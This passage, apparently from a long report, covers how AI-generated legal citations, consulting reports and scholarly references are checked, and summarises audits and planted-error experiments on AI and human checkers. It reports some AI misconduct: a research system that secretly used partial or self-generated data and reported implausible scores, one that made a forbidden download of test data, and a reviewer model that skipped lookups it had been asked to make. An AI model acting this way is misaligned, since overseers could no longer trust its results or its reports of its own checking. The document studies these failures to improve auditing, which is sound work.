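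Newer tests find faults that are harder to check than an invented citation. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes research by the legal AI company Harvey on AI-written briefs. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments or relied on decisions that a court had set aside.

Charlotin compared legal tech vendors' past and present marketing claims about hallucinations and found that most vendors had overclaimed and later backtracked, at least implicitly, according to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026).

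Some lawyers may not even realise that they are using an AI tool. In November 2026, the Guardian reported that a senior English prosecutor had cited an invented case. The paper understood that it came from an AI response during a web search, according to the excerpt in guestposter (2026), *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?*

### The legal method of verification

Courts have no single procedure for finding false citations, but the cases above show five things that make finding them possible. Each citation has an identifier, which anyone can look up in a registry, and an opponent has a reason to check it. A named person is responsible for the filing, and the court can punish that person.

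The identifier in a case citation is a short code, such as 678 F. Supp. 3d 443, which gives the volume, series and first page where *Mata v. Avianca* is published. A model can easily produce a code in the right format, and some of the invented cases in *Ayinde* and *Johnson* had codes that belonged to unrelated judgments. The code still helps because a checker can use it to find one document and compare it with the citation.

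Free Law Project, a non-profit, can quickly check citations against the more than 18 million in its CourtListener database. A developer can submit a whole brief, and the service flags any citations it can't find. Hicks says the service checks only whether a case exists. To find out whether the case is still valid, a lawyer also needs a citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated it.

**The opponent** found the false citations in *Mata*, *Ayinde* and *Johnson*. Opponents have a strong incentive to check citations, but they don't always do so. In June 2026, a federal judge in Mississippi removed lawyers on both sides of a fee dispute because both sides had filed AI errors (Robert, 2026, *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiff and defense attorneys over AI errors*). Courts have also started to criticise lawyers who overlook their opponents' fake citations. In at least two cases, judges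 refused to award them fees or grant relief (ABA Journal, *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps*).

Whoever signs a document is usually responsible for it. This rule prevents the excuse that someone else was supposed to check, which each of the Butler Snow lawyers could have made. But the rule alone doesn't make anyone check the citations. Cranford, for example, signed without checking them.

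**Sanctions** range from a warning to suspension, and in extreme cases English courts can refer a lawyer to the police. It is unclear whether sanctions deter people. The number of recorded cases grew rapidly for years after *Mata*, and Charlotin attributes the recent decline mainly to better technology. But nobody can observe how many lawyers checked their citations for fear of a penalty.

### KPMG, Deloitte and EY

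In October 2025, the accounting and consulting firm KPMG published a report on how companies use AI agents to serve customers. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text and invented citations, examined its 45 citations. Going Concern's *KPMG Redefines Excellence in the Age of AI by Using AI* quotes the results:

| GPTZero's finding | Citations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accurately points to a real source | 5 | 11% |
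| Real source, but with a paraphrased title or invented details | 28 | 62% |
| Too vague or flawed to identify | 12 | 27% |

City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* reports that 40 of the 45 titles (89%) were fake, which matches the table. GPTZero matched 28 of those 40 to real sources, so at most 12 of the 45 (27%) were wholly invented, though a reader could easily conclude that all 40 were. The rate depends on whether a fake title for a real source counts as a fake citation.

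The case studies were worse. According to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*, KPMG made false claims about the use of AI at the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London, all of which disputed the claims. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, but the Financial Times verified them, and KPMG withdrew the report. AB magazine's *AI content review is crucial* dates GPTZero's investigation to June 2026, about eight months after publication, compared with the eight days the prisoner's lawyers took in *Johnson*.

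In Deloitte's best-known case, its Australian arm delivered a review of a welfare compliance system to the Australian government in 2025. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found about 20 errors in the report, including references to publications that don't exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte submitted a corrected version and agreed to refund the final instalment of the contract, which was worth about A$440,000 in total. According to AB magazine, a similar problem came to light a month later at Deloitte Canada, which also amended its report.

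No opposing party had an incentive to check the report, but Rudge's specialist knowledge allowed him to spot the false references. The government had received and published the report without noticing them. Anybody could have checked the invented quotation by opening the judgment.

In May 2026, EY Canada withdrew a 2025 report on loyalty schemes after one investigation found that up to 60% of its references were hallucinated. The executive summary valued the world's loyalty points at more than $200 billion, of which 30–50%, or $60–100 billion, were unused. Later pages put the unused points alone above $200 billion. The two estimates of unused points differ by at least a factor of two, so at least one must be wrong, and a reader can notice this without opening any of the sources.

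### What exists for a compiled statistic

A research agent's table of court decisions has some of the safeguards lawyers rely on, but the statistic calculated from the table has few of them.

| Part of the legal method | For one row of the table | For the count or average |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Usually a docket number or neutral citation | None |
| Registry | Court databases, with gaps | Only if someone has published the same quantity |
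| Opponent | Perhaps the lawyer named in the row | Only if somebody objects to the figure |
| Responsible person | Whoever publishes the table, if they accept the role | The same person |
| Sanction | Mostly loss of reputation | The same, or a refund if a contract allows it |

If the agent supplies an identifier for each row of a compiled table, a reader can check that the record exists in almost the same way as a case cited in a legal brief. For data on medical device recalls, the identifier could be the recall number. Figures without such codes are harder to trace. No single company is in a position to deny a false average for 400 companies, as UBS could with a false claim about itself.

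Publishing the rows can partly substitute for an opponent. A lawyer wrongly listed as fined has a strong reason to complain, but one the agent missed does not and may be glad of the omission. Complaints will therefore remove false rows much more often than they add missing ones. As shown earlier, this imbalance can make a count less accurate.

Legal filings are better protected against omissions than statistical counts are. English solicitors must tell the court about relevant cases that they know of, and opponents have a reason to cite the ones that hurt the other side. These checks don't produce a complete list of precedents, but a court needs only the important ones. A count of all decisions in 2025 must also include the minor warnings that no one has a reason to bring up.

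## How bibliometric audits check references and databases

Bibliometrics is the statistical study of publications and citations. Researchers in the field have long checked reference lists and databases for errors, and have recently begun looking for references invented by AI. Bibliometric auditors can compare millions of references with public registries, whereas courts usually depend on an opponent to notice a false citation. Auditors can also calculate an error rate, because they know how many references they checked.

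An agent's table of court decisions resembles a reference list, so much of the method carries over.

### The audit routine

The auditor first decides what to count, such as single references or papers with at least one invented reference. They then scan a defined set of papers, or a sample from it, and check each reference against registries such as Crossref, where publishers register DOIs, and PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical papers. People examine and classify the references that don't match by hand, and the auditor reports the result with its denominator.

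Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, followed this routine for all 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025. They extracted 741,656 references and kept those that mentioned one of these conferences or arXiv, a server for preprints. They compared each title with the titles in four databases, using this score:

similarity = 1 − *d* / (length of the longer title)

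Here *d* is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other. If no title in the databases scored at least 0.9, a person checked the reference. This threshold allows for misprints, but the wrong document can also pass it. "Harlow v. Denton Freight" and "Harlow v. Benton Freight" differ in one of 24 characters and score 0.96, although they could be different lawsuits.

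The program flagged 4,104 references in 2,950 papers. The researchers searched for these by hand and counted a reference as invented if they found no such work, or if they found a similar work but at least two key details in the reference were wrong. Only 295 of the flagged papers, one in ten, had an invented reference.

| Flagged references in the paper | Papers | Papers with a confirmed invention |
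|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 123 (5%) |
| 2 | 526 | 76 (14%) |
| 3 | 91 | 37 (41%) |
| 4 or more | 77 | 59 (77%) |

An auditor with little time could start with the 77 papers in the last row, but they include only a fifth of the affected papers. For an agent's table, it makes sense to group the failed rows by the search or website they came from, check the largest groups first, and then check the isolated failures.

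The share of affected papers rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. Sakai and colleagues call their count a lower bound because nobody looked at the references that the program accepted or filtered out.

### The *Lancet* audit

In May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published an audit of biomedical papers as a letter in *The Lancet*. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), it covered 2,471,758 papers dated January 2023 to 18 February 2026 from the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of full articles. These papers had about 125.6 million references, and the audit's program could test the 97.1 million that had a usable identifier.

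CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how a program checked references. The program looked up the record for each reference's identifier and compared it with the details in the citing paper. If they didn't match and a series of filters found no innocent explanation, it searched for the reference in PubMed, Crossref, Google Scholar and OpenAlex, an open index of research. A reference found under another identifier counted as an error, and one found in none of these databases counted as fabricated.

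The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, as Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports.

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | about 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (last quarter) |
| 1 January to 18 February 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

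The figure of 1 in 277 is the share of papers with fabricated references, or about 36 in 10,000. These papers had an average of 1.6 fabricated references each. The audited papers had about 39 testable references on average, so roughly one reference in 7,000 was fabricated in early 2026. The "12-fold" rise in many news reports also depends on the unit. It matches the last column up to the end of 2025, whereas the share of affected papers rose about tenfold from 2023 to early 2026.

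The program's precision was 91%, so about 360 of the 4,046 references were probably not fabricated. The team didn't estimate recall, and the audit left out about 28 million references that had no usable identifier. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) argued that the most blatant fakes are probably among the excluded references, because invented references often have invented DOIs that lead nowhere. If so, the true number could be much higher than 4,046.

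Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics, told Retraction Watch that the audit was simplistic because it didn't distinguish references that a paper's conclusions depend on from incidental ones. An auditor of court fines should likewise check the largest amounts most carefully.

Two of the news reports contain errors. Retraction Watch gives the number of fabricated references as 4,406, with two digits swapped. CIDRAP writes that 91% of 2,564 affected papers had one or two fabricated references, but 2,564 is itself 91% of the 2,810 affected papers. An agent that copied either figure would still pass a support check, because the figure matches the cited source.

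### *Nature*'s sample and the NeurIPS scan

In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) describe how *Nature*'s news team used a random sample of more than 4,000 publications from 2025. The company Grounded AI drew the sample, taking equal numbers per month from each of five large publishers. Its software checked the references and gave each publication a risk score. Journalists then examined the 100 most suspicious publications by hand. To check a reference, they tried its link or DOI, searched the web, and looked through the archive of the journal that had supposedly published the work.

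Of the 100 publications, 65 had at least one reference to a work that didn't seem to exist. In 22, the suspicious references were genuine. The other 13 remained unclear, partly because they cited regional journals in languages other than English.

The journalists found invented references in 65 of about 4,000 publications, or 1.6%, and extrapolated to more than 110,000 of the roughly 7 million scholarly publications of 2025. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 90,000 to 145,000. The study's design adds larger uncertainties. A few hundred other publications in the sample had some risk of invented references but weren't checked by hand, so 65 is too low. The sample was also split equally among five large publishers, which don't represent the whole literature.

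Checking the most suspicious rows of an agent's table first is an efficient way to find errors, but the error rate among those rows can't be used as the rate for the whole table. Here, the rate among the suspicious rows was 65%, while the rate in the sample was at least 1.6%. To estimate the whole table's error rate, an auditor should also check a random sample of the rows that look fine.

GPTZero, the company that examined KPMG's citations, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues list 100 invented citations, each confirmed by a person. They count 51 affected papers in one place and 53 in another, either of which is about 1.1% of the papers scanned. Thirteen of the 100 citations come from one paper.

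Their definition includes real papers with altered details. One entry is a real article credited to "John Doe and Jane Smith". Another has no matching title or author, but the people who cited it replied that they had meant a different, real paper and gave the correct reference. The company says it found hundreds of invented citations, so the 100 are a selection.

### Why the rates can't be compared

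| Audit | Set | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedical papers, 2025 | Papers with at least one reference that no database has | 0.2% |
| Naddaf and Quill | Publications from five publishers, 2025 | Publications with at least one reference that people couldn't find | 1.6% |
| Shmatko and colleagues | NeurIPS 2025 | Papers with at least one listed citation that is invented or has invented details | 1.1% |
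| Sakai and colleagues | Language technology papers, 2025 | Papers with at least one reference that is missing or wrong in two key details | 2.6% |

We can't conclude from this table that AI researchers invent references more often than doctors. The fields may well differ, but the teams also used different definitions, could test different kinds of references and did different amounts of checking by hand. Papers with longer reference lists also have more chances to include a bad one.

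Estimates for the same conference can vary with the definition and method. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) report that about one in twenty NeurIPS papers from 2025 has at least two likely invented references. That is more than four times GPTZero's rate, even though they require two bad references instead of one. They count nonexistent works and badly wrong author lists, but ignore a wrong year or venue. Their program, RefChecker, searches the web for references it can't match. They call the results only "likely" inventions, whereas GPTZero listed only references that a person had confirmed. The true rate could lie between the two.

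The gap is even wider for biomedical papers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references, including those in a 10% sample of recent PubMed Central papers. They estimate that 0.27% of PubMed Central references were invented as of August 2025. At about 51 references per paper, that is roughly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers, or 27 times the rate Topaz and colleagues found for the last quarter of 2025.

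Zhao and colleagues searched large databases for the title of every reference, and 95.1% matched at once. They then removed references to non-academic sources, repaired badly extracted titles and tried Google Scholar. Some references still didn't match, but this had also happened before chatbots existed, because of formatting problems and works that no database lists. The researchers used that earlier failure rate as a baseline and attributed the rise above it to AI, without trying to identify which individual references were invented.

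This method can count invented references without identifiers, which the *Lancet* audit left out. But anything else that has made references harder to match since 2022 also raises the count, such as citations to new works that the databases haven't added yet. Zhao and colleagues found more unmatched references in fields where more authors seem to write with AI, which supports their explanation but doesn't rule out others.

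A baseline can also help with an agent's table. Suppose an auditor can't find 4% of the genuine decisions in a list that people compiled, because court databases have gaps, and can't find 9% of the rows in the agent's table. If *b* is the first share and *u* the second, the estimated share of fabricated rows is

*f* = (*u* − *b*) / (1 − *b*) = 0.05/0.96 ≈ 5%

The estimate doesn't identify the fabricated rows, and it works only if the two lists cover similar courts. An agent that found more decisions from small courts would have more unmatched rows without inventing any.

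### Misprints, unindexed works and other false alarms

In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced to a source. İlter repeated the audit after a reader's question and now puts the rate of fabricated references at 0.14%, or 13 of 9,012 (*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, 2026).

None of the 939 citations that the first audit flagged was a fabricated reference. That audit had extracted the references from PDF files, and the extraction often lost the spaces between words, so DOIs ran into the text that followed them and no longer resolved. The second audit automatically verified 652 of the flagged citations as real works. Another 208 matched no reference and were probably scraps of tables and captions.

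The first audit also missed the real fabrications. It had extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers, and those papers accounted for nine of the 13 fabrications. Anyone auditing an agent's table should therefore count its rows before and after loading it into a checking program.

For the second audit, İlter read the reference lists from the authors' source files and sorted the results into more categories. "Not found" means every search finished without a match, and "not checked" means at least one search failed or the entry had too little text. Court websites are often down or block automated visitors, so an auditor of court decisions needs the same distinction. A manual review of another 326 references found 19 real works that the databases didn't list. İlter prepared these verdicts with an AI assistant, and no second person checked them independently.

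Nine of the 13 fabrications combined parts of real publications. Two had the correct identifier of the work they distorted, so checking only the identifier would not have exposed them, as with *El Gendi v. Camden*.

Registries contain errors too. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2026) checked computing education papers against the digital library of their publisher, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). It examined 828 references whose authors seemed not to match the library's records. In 229 of these, the reference was correct in the paper itself but wrong in the library's copy. The team also searched for references whose titles they couldn't match. The two searches produced 464 references suspected of being invented, of which only 30 were confirmed.

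Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, measured false alarms by running five free checking tools on 104 references that they had verified by hand.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Real references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

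The test is small, and some of the flags may have been mild formatting warnings. Russinovich and colleagues don't count minor discrepancies as inventions, so RefChecker's false alarms don't show that half of the references they report as invented are real works.

In the earlier table of 400 court decisions, 20 were fabricated. A checker with RefChecker's error rates would flag about 19 of the fabricated rows and about 193 of the 380 real ones. The auditor would have to look up the flagged rows by hand, more than half of the table, but would find nearly all the fabrications. Deleting every flagged row without looking it up would remove about ten real decisions for each fake one.

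### How often human authors misrepresent their sources

All of these audits are existence checks, whereas quotation-accuracy reviews are support checks. A "quotation" here is any statement that an author attributes to a source, with or without quotation marks. Reviewers take quotations from published articles, read the cited sources and decide whether the sources support them.

Christopher Baethge and Hannah Jergas pooled 46 such studies from medicine, covering about 32,000 quotations, in a 2025 meta-analysis. Of the quotations, 16.9% were wrong (95% interval 14.1% to 20.0%), and about half of the errors were major. They used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true error rate differs between studies and keeps the largest studies from dominating the average. The rates varied widely, so 16.9% is an average over many journals and standards rather than a fixed rate for human writing.

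The *Lancet* letter, as quoted by CIDRAP, gives a higher figure: about one in four references in medical journals "contains errors". These could include misspelled names as well as unsupported claims. Baethge and Jergas's earlier review, from 2015, put the rate of quotation errors at about 25%.

Research agents mostly had higher error rates than people, at 21–50% of citations in DeepTRACE and 23–61% of cited sentences in *Cited but Not Verified*. The comparison is rough because the agents wrote about other subjects and AI judges graded them by stricter or different rules. The human rate is still far from zero, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a table compiled by people is free of errors.

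An auditor of a compiled dataset should also report major and minor errors separately, because readers couldn't judge whether to trust the average fine from a single error rate that mixes wrong fines with misspelled names.

### Phantom references before AI

Researchers cited nonexistent sources long before chatbots existed. The publisher Elsevier's instructions for authors included a sample reference to a nonexistent article, "The art of writing a scientific article" by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton, dated 2000. In 2017, the management scholar Anne-Wil Harzing described how the statistician Pieter Kroonenberg had tried to trace it. Web of Science, a large citation database, listed nearly 400 papers that cited it, most of them conference papers. Apparently, many authors had filled in a template without removing the sample reference.

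In an older case, writers credited a real article to an author who did not exist. A Czech physician published "O úplavici" ("On dysentery") in 1887, and later writers took the title for the author's name. *Fictional biomedical bibliographies in the Era of ChatGPT* recounts that they copied the mistake from one another without opening the original. A well-known index of medical zoology then listed the author as "Dr. O. Uplavici", adding a doctorate.

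A large number of citations is therefore poor evidence that a source exists. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title, so their method would probably have accepted the Elsevier example. They also found a growing number of titles that Google Scholar lists only because other papers cite them. An auditor checking an agent's table should accept a court decision only after opening the ruling or finding it in the court's own records.

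### Comparing databases

Bibliometricians find missing records by comparing databases. They match records by identifier, or by title, author and year if there is none, and separate those that appear in both databases from those in only one. They then break down the unmatched records by language, field and year, because a database can cover one group almost completely and another poorly.

In 2016, Philippe Mongeon and Adèle Paul-Hus compared the journals covered by Web of Science and its main competitor, Scopus, with those listed in Ulrich's, a broad directory of periodicals. Web of Science covered 13,605 active scholarly journals and Scopus covered 20,346, while Ulrich's listed 63,013. Both databases overrepresented English-language journals and covered science and medicine better than the social sciences and humanities. A count of publications from either one would therefore understate the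 humanities relative to medicine, even if every record in it were correct. Both databases have changed since then, so these numbers are out of date.

Comparisons can also reveal records that don't belong. *uCite*, a dataset of citations between biomedical papers, merges nine public sources and filters out unreliable entries. One source listed 1,645 references for one paper, of which 933 were unreliable. Some errors occurred because a source gave an older paper the references of its later update. In court data, the same mistake would attach the fine from an amended order to the original ruling.

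Duplicates can distort a trend even in a publisher's own records. Denny and colleagues found an apparent drop in computing education publications around 2010. Until 2009, the ACM's library listed papers from one major conference twice, once in the proceedings and once in a bulletin. The two copies had different DOIs, so removing repeated DOIs wouldn't have caught them. An auditor who sees a sudden jump or drop in an agent's figures should check whether the source changed how it records cases that year.

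Comparing databases is the only method in this section that can find decisions missing from an agent's table. For example, matching the lists from Charlotin, Westlaw and Lexis case by case would identify the decisions missing from each, which UNC Law Library's comparison of totals could not do.

The lists have to come from separate searches, so a table that an agent built from Charlotin's database can't reveal anything that Charlotin missed.

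## Experiments on who can catch the errors

The bibliometric audits mostly couldn't show how many errors they had missed. Researchers who plant errors have a full list of them, so they can measure what share a checker catches. Several teams have done this with specialists, AI auditors and people using AI auditors.

### Specialists checking reports in their own field

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited doctoral students who had published in fields such as public health and control theory. Each student wrote six research questions in their speciality, received reports on them from three research agents, and chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. They then judged whether the published literature supported each of about 40 claims per report.

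The claims included 143 hidden tests with known answers. In 120 of these, the researchers had altered a real sentence to make it wrong, for example by reversing cause and effect. The other 23 were true. The specialists knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

Working alone, the specialists got 87 of 143 tests right (60.8%). They must have accepted at least 33 of the 120 false claims, even if they misjudged every true one. Someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%, but they had no reason to do that, since 73% of the claims without planted errors were sound.

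Huang and colleagues then ran three rounds of a procedure called audit-then-score, each with a stronger AI agent than the last. In each round, the agent checked the same claims and submitted a verdict with evidence wherever it disagreed with the current label. The specialist compared the two arguments and changed the label only if the agent's was stronger. The agent was then scored against the revised labels.

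| Round | Agent the specialists audited | Hidden tests right | Claims that needed expert work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% | 621 |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 |

The specialists checked the same claims in every round, and no comparison group rechecked them without an agent. Some of the improvement may therefore come simply from checking the claims again.

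In a breakdown of the decisions, whose totals match round 1, the agent was right on 104 of the 143 tests, the specialists alone on 87, and the specialists after seeing its arguments on 115. When only the agent was right, the specialists accepted its correction in 32 of 40 cases. When only the specialists were right, the agent misled them in 4 of 23. Both were wrong in 16 cases, and the audit corrected none.

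Huang and colleagues also had agents audit one another. Each agent compared its own verdicts with another agent's and chose between them. In every pairing, the chosen verdicts were more accurate than the audited agent's own, and it made little difference which agent did the auditing. The researchers conclude that the evidence the agents had gathered limited accuracy more than their skill at judging it did. Similarly, an auditor that only compares two tables of court decisions can't add a decision missing from both.

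### What logs and code add

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah of Carnegie Mellon University tested whether an auditor needs more than the finished paper to find faults in AI-run research. They examined two open-source systems that run machine learning experiments and write papers about them, looking for four faults: choosing unsuitable test datasets, letting test data leak into training, misusing performance measures, and reporting only the runs that did best on the test data.

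For each fault they assembled 200 cases, half of them faulty, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge each case twice.

| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Faulty cases caught | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Sound cases wrongly flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |

With the paper alone, the auditor did about as well as random guessing. When it had more than the paper, its accuracy improved most for leaked test data, from 45.5% to 80.0%. But the systems had rarely or never produced that fault themselves, so the researchers wrote it into the code and changed the logs to match. Evidence of a fault that occurs naturally may be harder to find.

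Luo and colleagues also found silent sampling. They had secretly made 20% or 30% of the test labels wrong, so a system tested on the full dataset could hardly score above 80% or 70%, respectively. But one system reported 97% to 100% in four of 20 runs. In those runs it had used only part of the data or generated its own, and its papers didn't always disclose this. The implausibly high scores revealed the problem, but a partial dataset that produced a plausible score would have been much harder to notice.

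### How the organisation of a trace affects an audit

Queen, Ciucă and colleagues at Stanford and other institutions built a research system that saves every query, result and version of its code in order. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), they took 50 claims from the system's report on classifying variable stars and altered 25 to make the research look better. Some changes inflated a number, and others removed a caveat or described a validation step that never took place. They repeated this with five different selections of claims.

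An auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol identified the altered claims with an F1 of 0.965 when it could search the trace, or about two mistakes per 50 claims, counting both missed alterations and false flags. With the report alone, its F1 fell to 0.268. This is lower than the 0.667 it would have scored by flagging all 50 claims, partly because it could answer "uncertain", which earned no credit.

The same auditor did worse on traces from two other research systems. One report gave a coverage figure as 58.7% instead of 44.3%, and only three of six audits caught the error, because the summary in the trace pointed to another file for the real number. In another trace, all three audits missed that a warning had been deleted, because the evidence for it was scattered over separate experiments. An auditor could likewise check a table of court fines more easily if each row linked directly to the passage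 of the ruling that states the amount.

Queen and colleagues designed these tests, and the comparisons favour their own system. Their auditor also found an error that nobody had planted. In a project on predicting the effects of protein mutations, it traced some of the system's predictions to a forbidden download of test data and identified the round when it happened. The team went back to an earlier save point and reran the work.

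### Eight reviewers with and without an audit agent

Queen and colleagues then put 36 errors into an AI-written paper and gave it to eight machine learning researchers, randomly split into two groups of four. Each researcher had an hour with the paper and the code. One group also had the research logs and an audit agent that could answer questions about them. The other group could not use any AI tools.

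| | Paper and code only | With logs and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported, all four reviewers | 21 | 33 |
| Reports that matched a planted error | 1 | 14 |
| Planted errors found per reviewer | 0.25 | 3.50 |

Queen and colleagues report that the second group found 14 times as many valid errors, but the ratio depends on a single error found by one person in the first group. If that group had found two, the ratio would have been seven, so the direction of the result is more convincing than its size. The trial also can't separate the effect of the logs from that of the AI, since one group had both and the other had neither.

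Even the reviewers who had an audit agent each found only about a tenth of the 36 planted errors. Nineteen of their 33 reports matched none of these errors, and the study doesn't establish how many of those 19 were real faults in the paper rather than false alarms.

### Checking a claim and investigating from scratch

In all these experiments, the auditor starts with a claim or a finished paper. An investigator who starts with raw records must also work out what is worth claiming. The AI benchmark whose word limit came from an agent's faulty count tests this task.

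In the test, 12 models had to work out what had happened, and why, from the logs of an obscure German wiki that a group of AI agents had turned into a message board. Human investigators had already published a report on the incident, and the test uses 38 findings from it that the logs could support. A model's coverage of these findings makes up 70% of its score, and how well its summary conveys the story makes up the other 30%.

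Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score, 51.5%, although in some runs it switched to an older model partway through. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.6% with two hours and 29% with ten minutes. These scores measure agreement with the human report, so the models got no credit for correct discoveries that the human investigators had missed.

The creators expect models to do well when asked whether each finding is true, but they haven't tested this. An auditor who asks a model "Is the $5,000 fine in this row correct?" is giving it the easier task. Asking "What is wrong with this table?" is closer to the wiki investigation, and a short answer doesn't mean the table is nearly right.

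Missing information is especially hard to notice. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested whether AI models and two commercial review tools could find them. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions of information from a paper.

### Checkers that share the author's errors

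Pooling helps because different systems miss different errors. It helps less than the number of systems suggests, because models also make many of the same mistakes. Kohli measured this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) by giving nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Each question had answers from 100 people, and the majority answer counted as correct. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *ρ* between their errors, they are worth this many independent judges:

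effective judges = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *ρ*)

Nine model judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The same calculation for human annotators gave 5.8. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together.

Models from the same family share more errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product descriptions for online shops, found an average correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Suppose an agent gets 10% of the rows in a 400-row table wrong, and a checker also misjudges 10% of the rows. If *p* is that error rate, the share of rows on which both go wrong is

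*p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

| Checker | Wrong rows that the checker also gets wrong (of 40) |
|---|---|
| Same model family (*ρ* = 0.53) | 23 |
| Different family (*ρ* = 0.34) | 16 |
| Fully independent (*ρ* = 0) | 4 |

The correlations could be quite different for court decisions, and two models that both misread a ruling may enter different amounts, which would expose the error. Still, a checker from another company is only a modest improvement and is far from independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) likewise finds that changing the model family, the style of the instructions or the training run doesn't remove shared errors.

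A model might judge work by its own model family more leniently. In the wiki investigation, OpenAI's models were less likely than others to conclude that an AI company was behind the agents, which came from OpenAI. But when the creators replaced OpenAI's name with Anthropic's in the logs, OpenAI's models were still less likely to reach that conclusion, and the test found no significant bias in favour of any company. This evidence comes from one incident, and a model might recognise its family's writing style even with the names changed.

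A claim is more likely to be wrong when checkers disagree about it. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an expert who could not see an AI verifier's verdicts reviewed 100 claims it had accepted and found five of them wrong. Of the claims that a second AI judge had disputed, 27.3% were wrong, compared with 2.2% of the others. The 27.3% is probably only three of 11 claims, so the size of the difference is uncertain. All five errors were small deviations, but small deviations matter in a table of numbers. One gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170.

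### False alarms

Many studies of AI checkers count only the errors the checkers catch. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, for instance, so there may have been many alongside the 93 pooled catches.

As with the reference checkers described earlier, false alarms can outnumber real catches when errors are rare. If five papers in 100 were faulty, Luo and colleagues' auditor would flag about four of them and 28 or 29 sound ones, even with logs and code, so only one flag in eight would be right. In the experiment, about seven in ten flags were right because half the cases were faulty.

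Experts confirmed nearly all the fabrications they checked among those flagged by Chen and colleagues' coding agent, so an AI auditor can avoid most false alarms. That agent compared specific numbers with the code behind them, while the Carnegie Mellon auditor had to judge whether a choice of dataset or measure was appropriate. Checking whether a ruling contains "$5,000" is like the coding agent's task, while deciding whether a costs order counts as a fine is closer to the Carnegie Mellon auditor's.

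### Checks that a model can skip

AI checkers don't always go through every row, although one argument for using them is that they can do so without getting tired. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review short company briefs written by a smaller Claude model. Each brief had nine figures, which the reviewer could look up one line at a time in the companies' official filings. Lijo planted one wrong figure in 30% of the briefs.

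When told the true error rate, the reviewer left no wrong figure in any of 40 briefs. When told that only 3% of drafts had an error, it looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and wrong figures remained in 22.5% of the briefs. Adding an instruction to treat the stated record as unverified lowered that share only to 17.5%. But whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed the error, it corrected the figure.

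The instructions also set a penalty for each lookup and each missed error, so skipping the checks was sensible given what the reviewer had been told. The study was small and tested only one model, but it suggests leaving any praise of the agent that compiled the table out of the reviewer's instructions. The auditor can also count the reviewer's lookups in the log instead of relying on its claim that it checked everything.

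A checking program that runs automatically avoids this problem. In *PaperAnchor* (2026), Nguyen and Bagci had AI agents revise papers containing planted wrong numbers. For each number an agent wrote or changed, it also had to write a few lines of code that calculated the number from the raw data. When running this check was optional for the main writing agent, as many planted errors remained as with no check, but when the check ran automatically after every edit, none remained.

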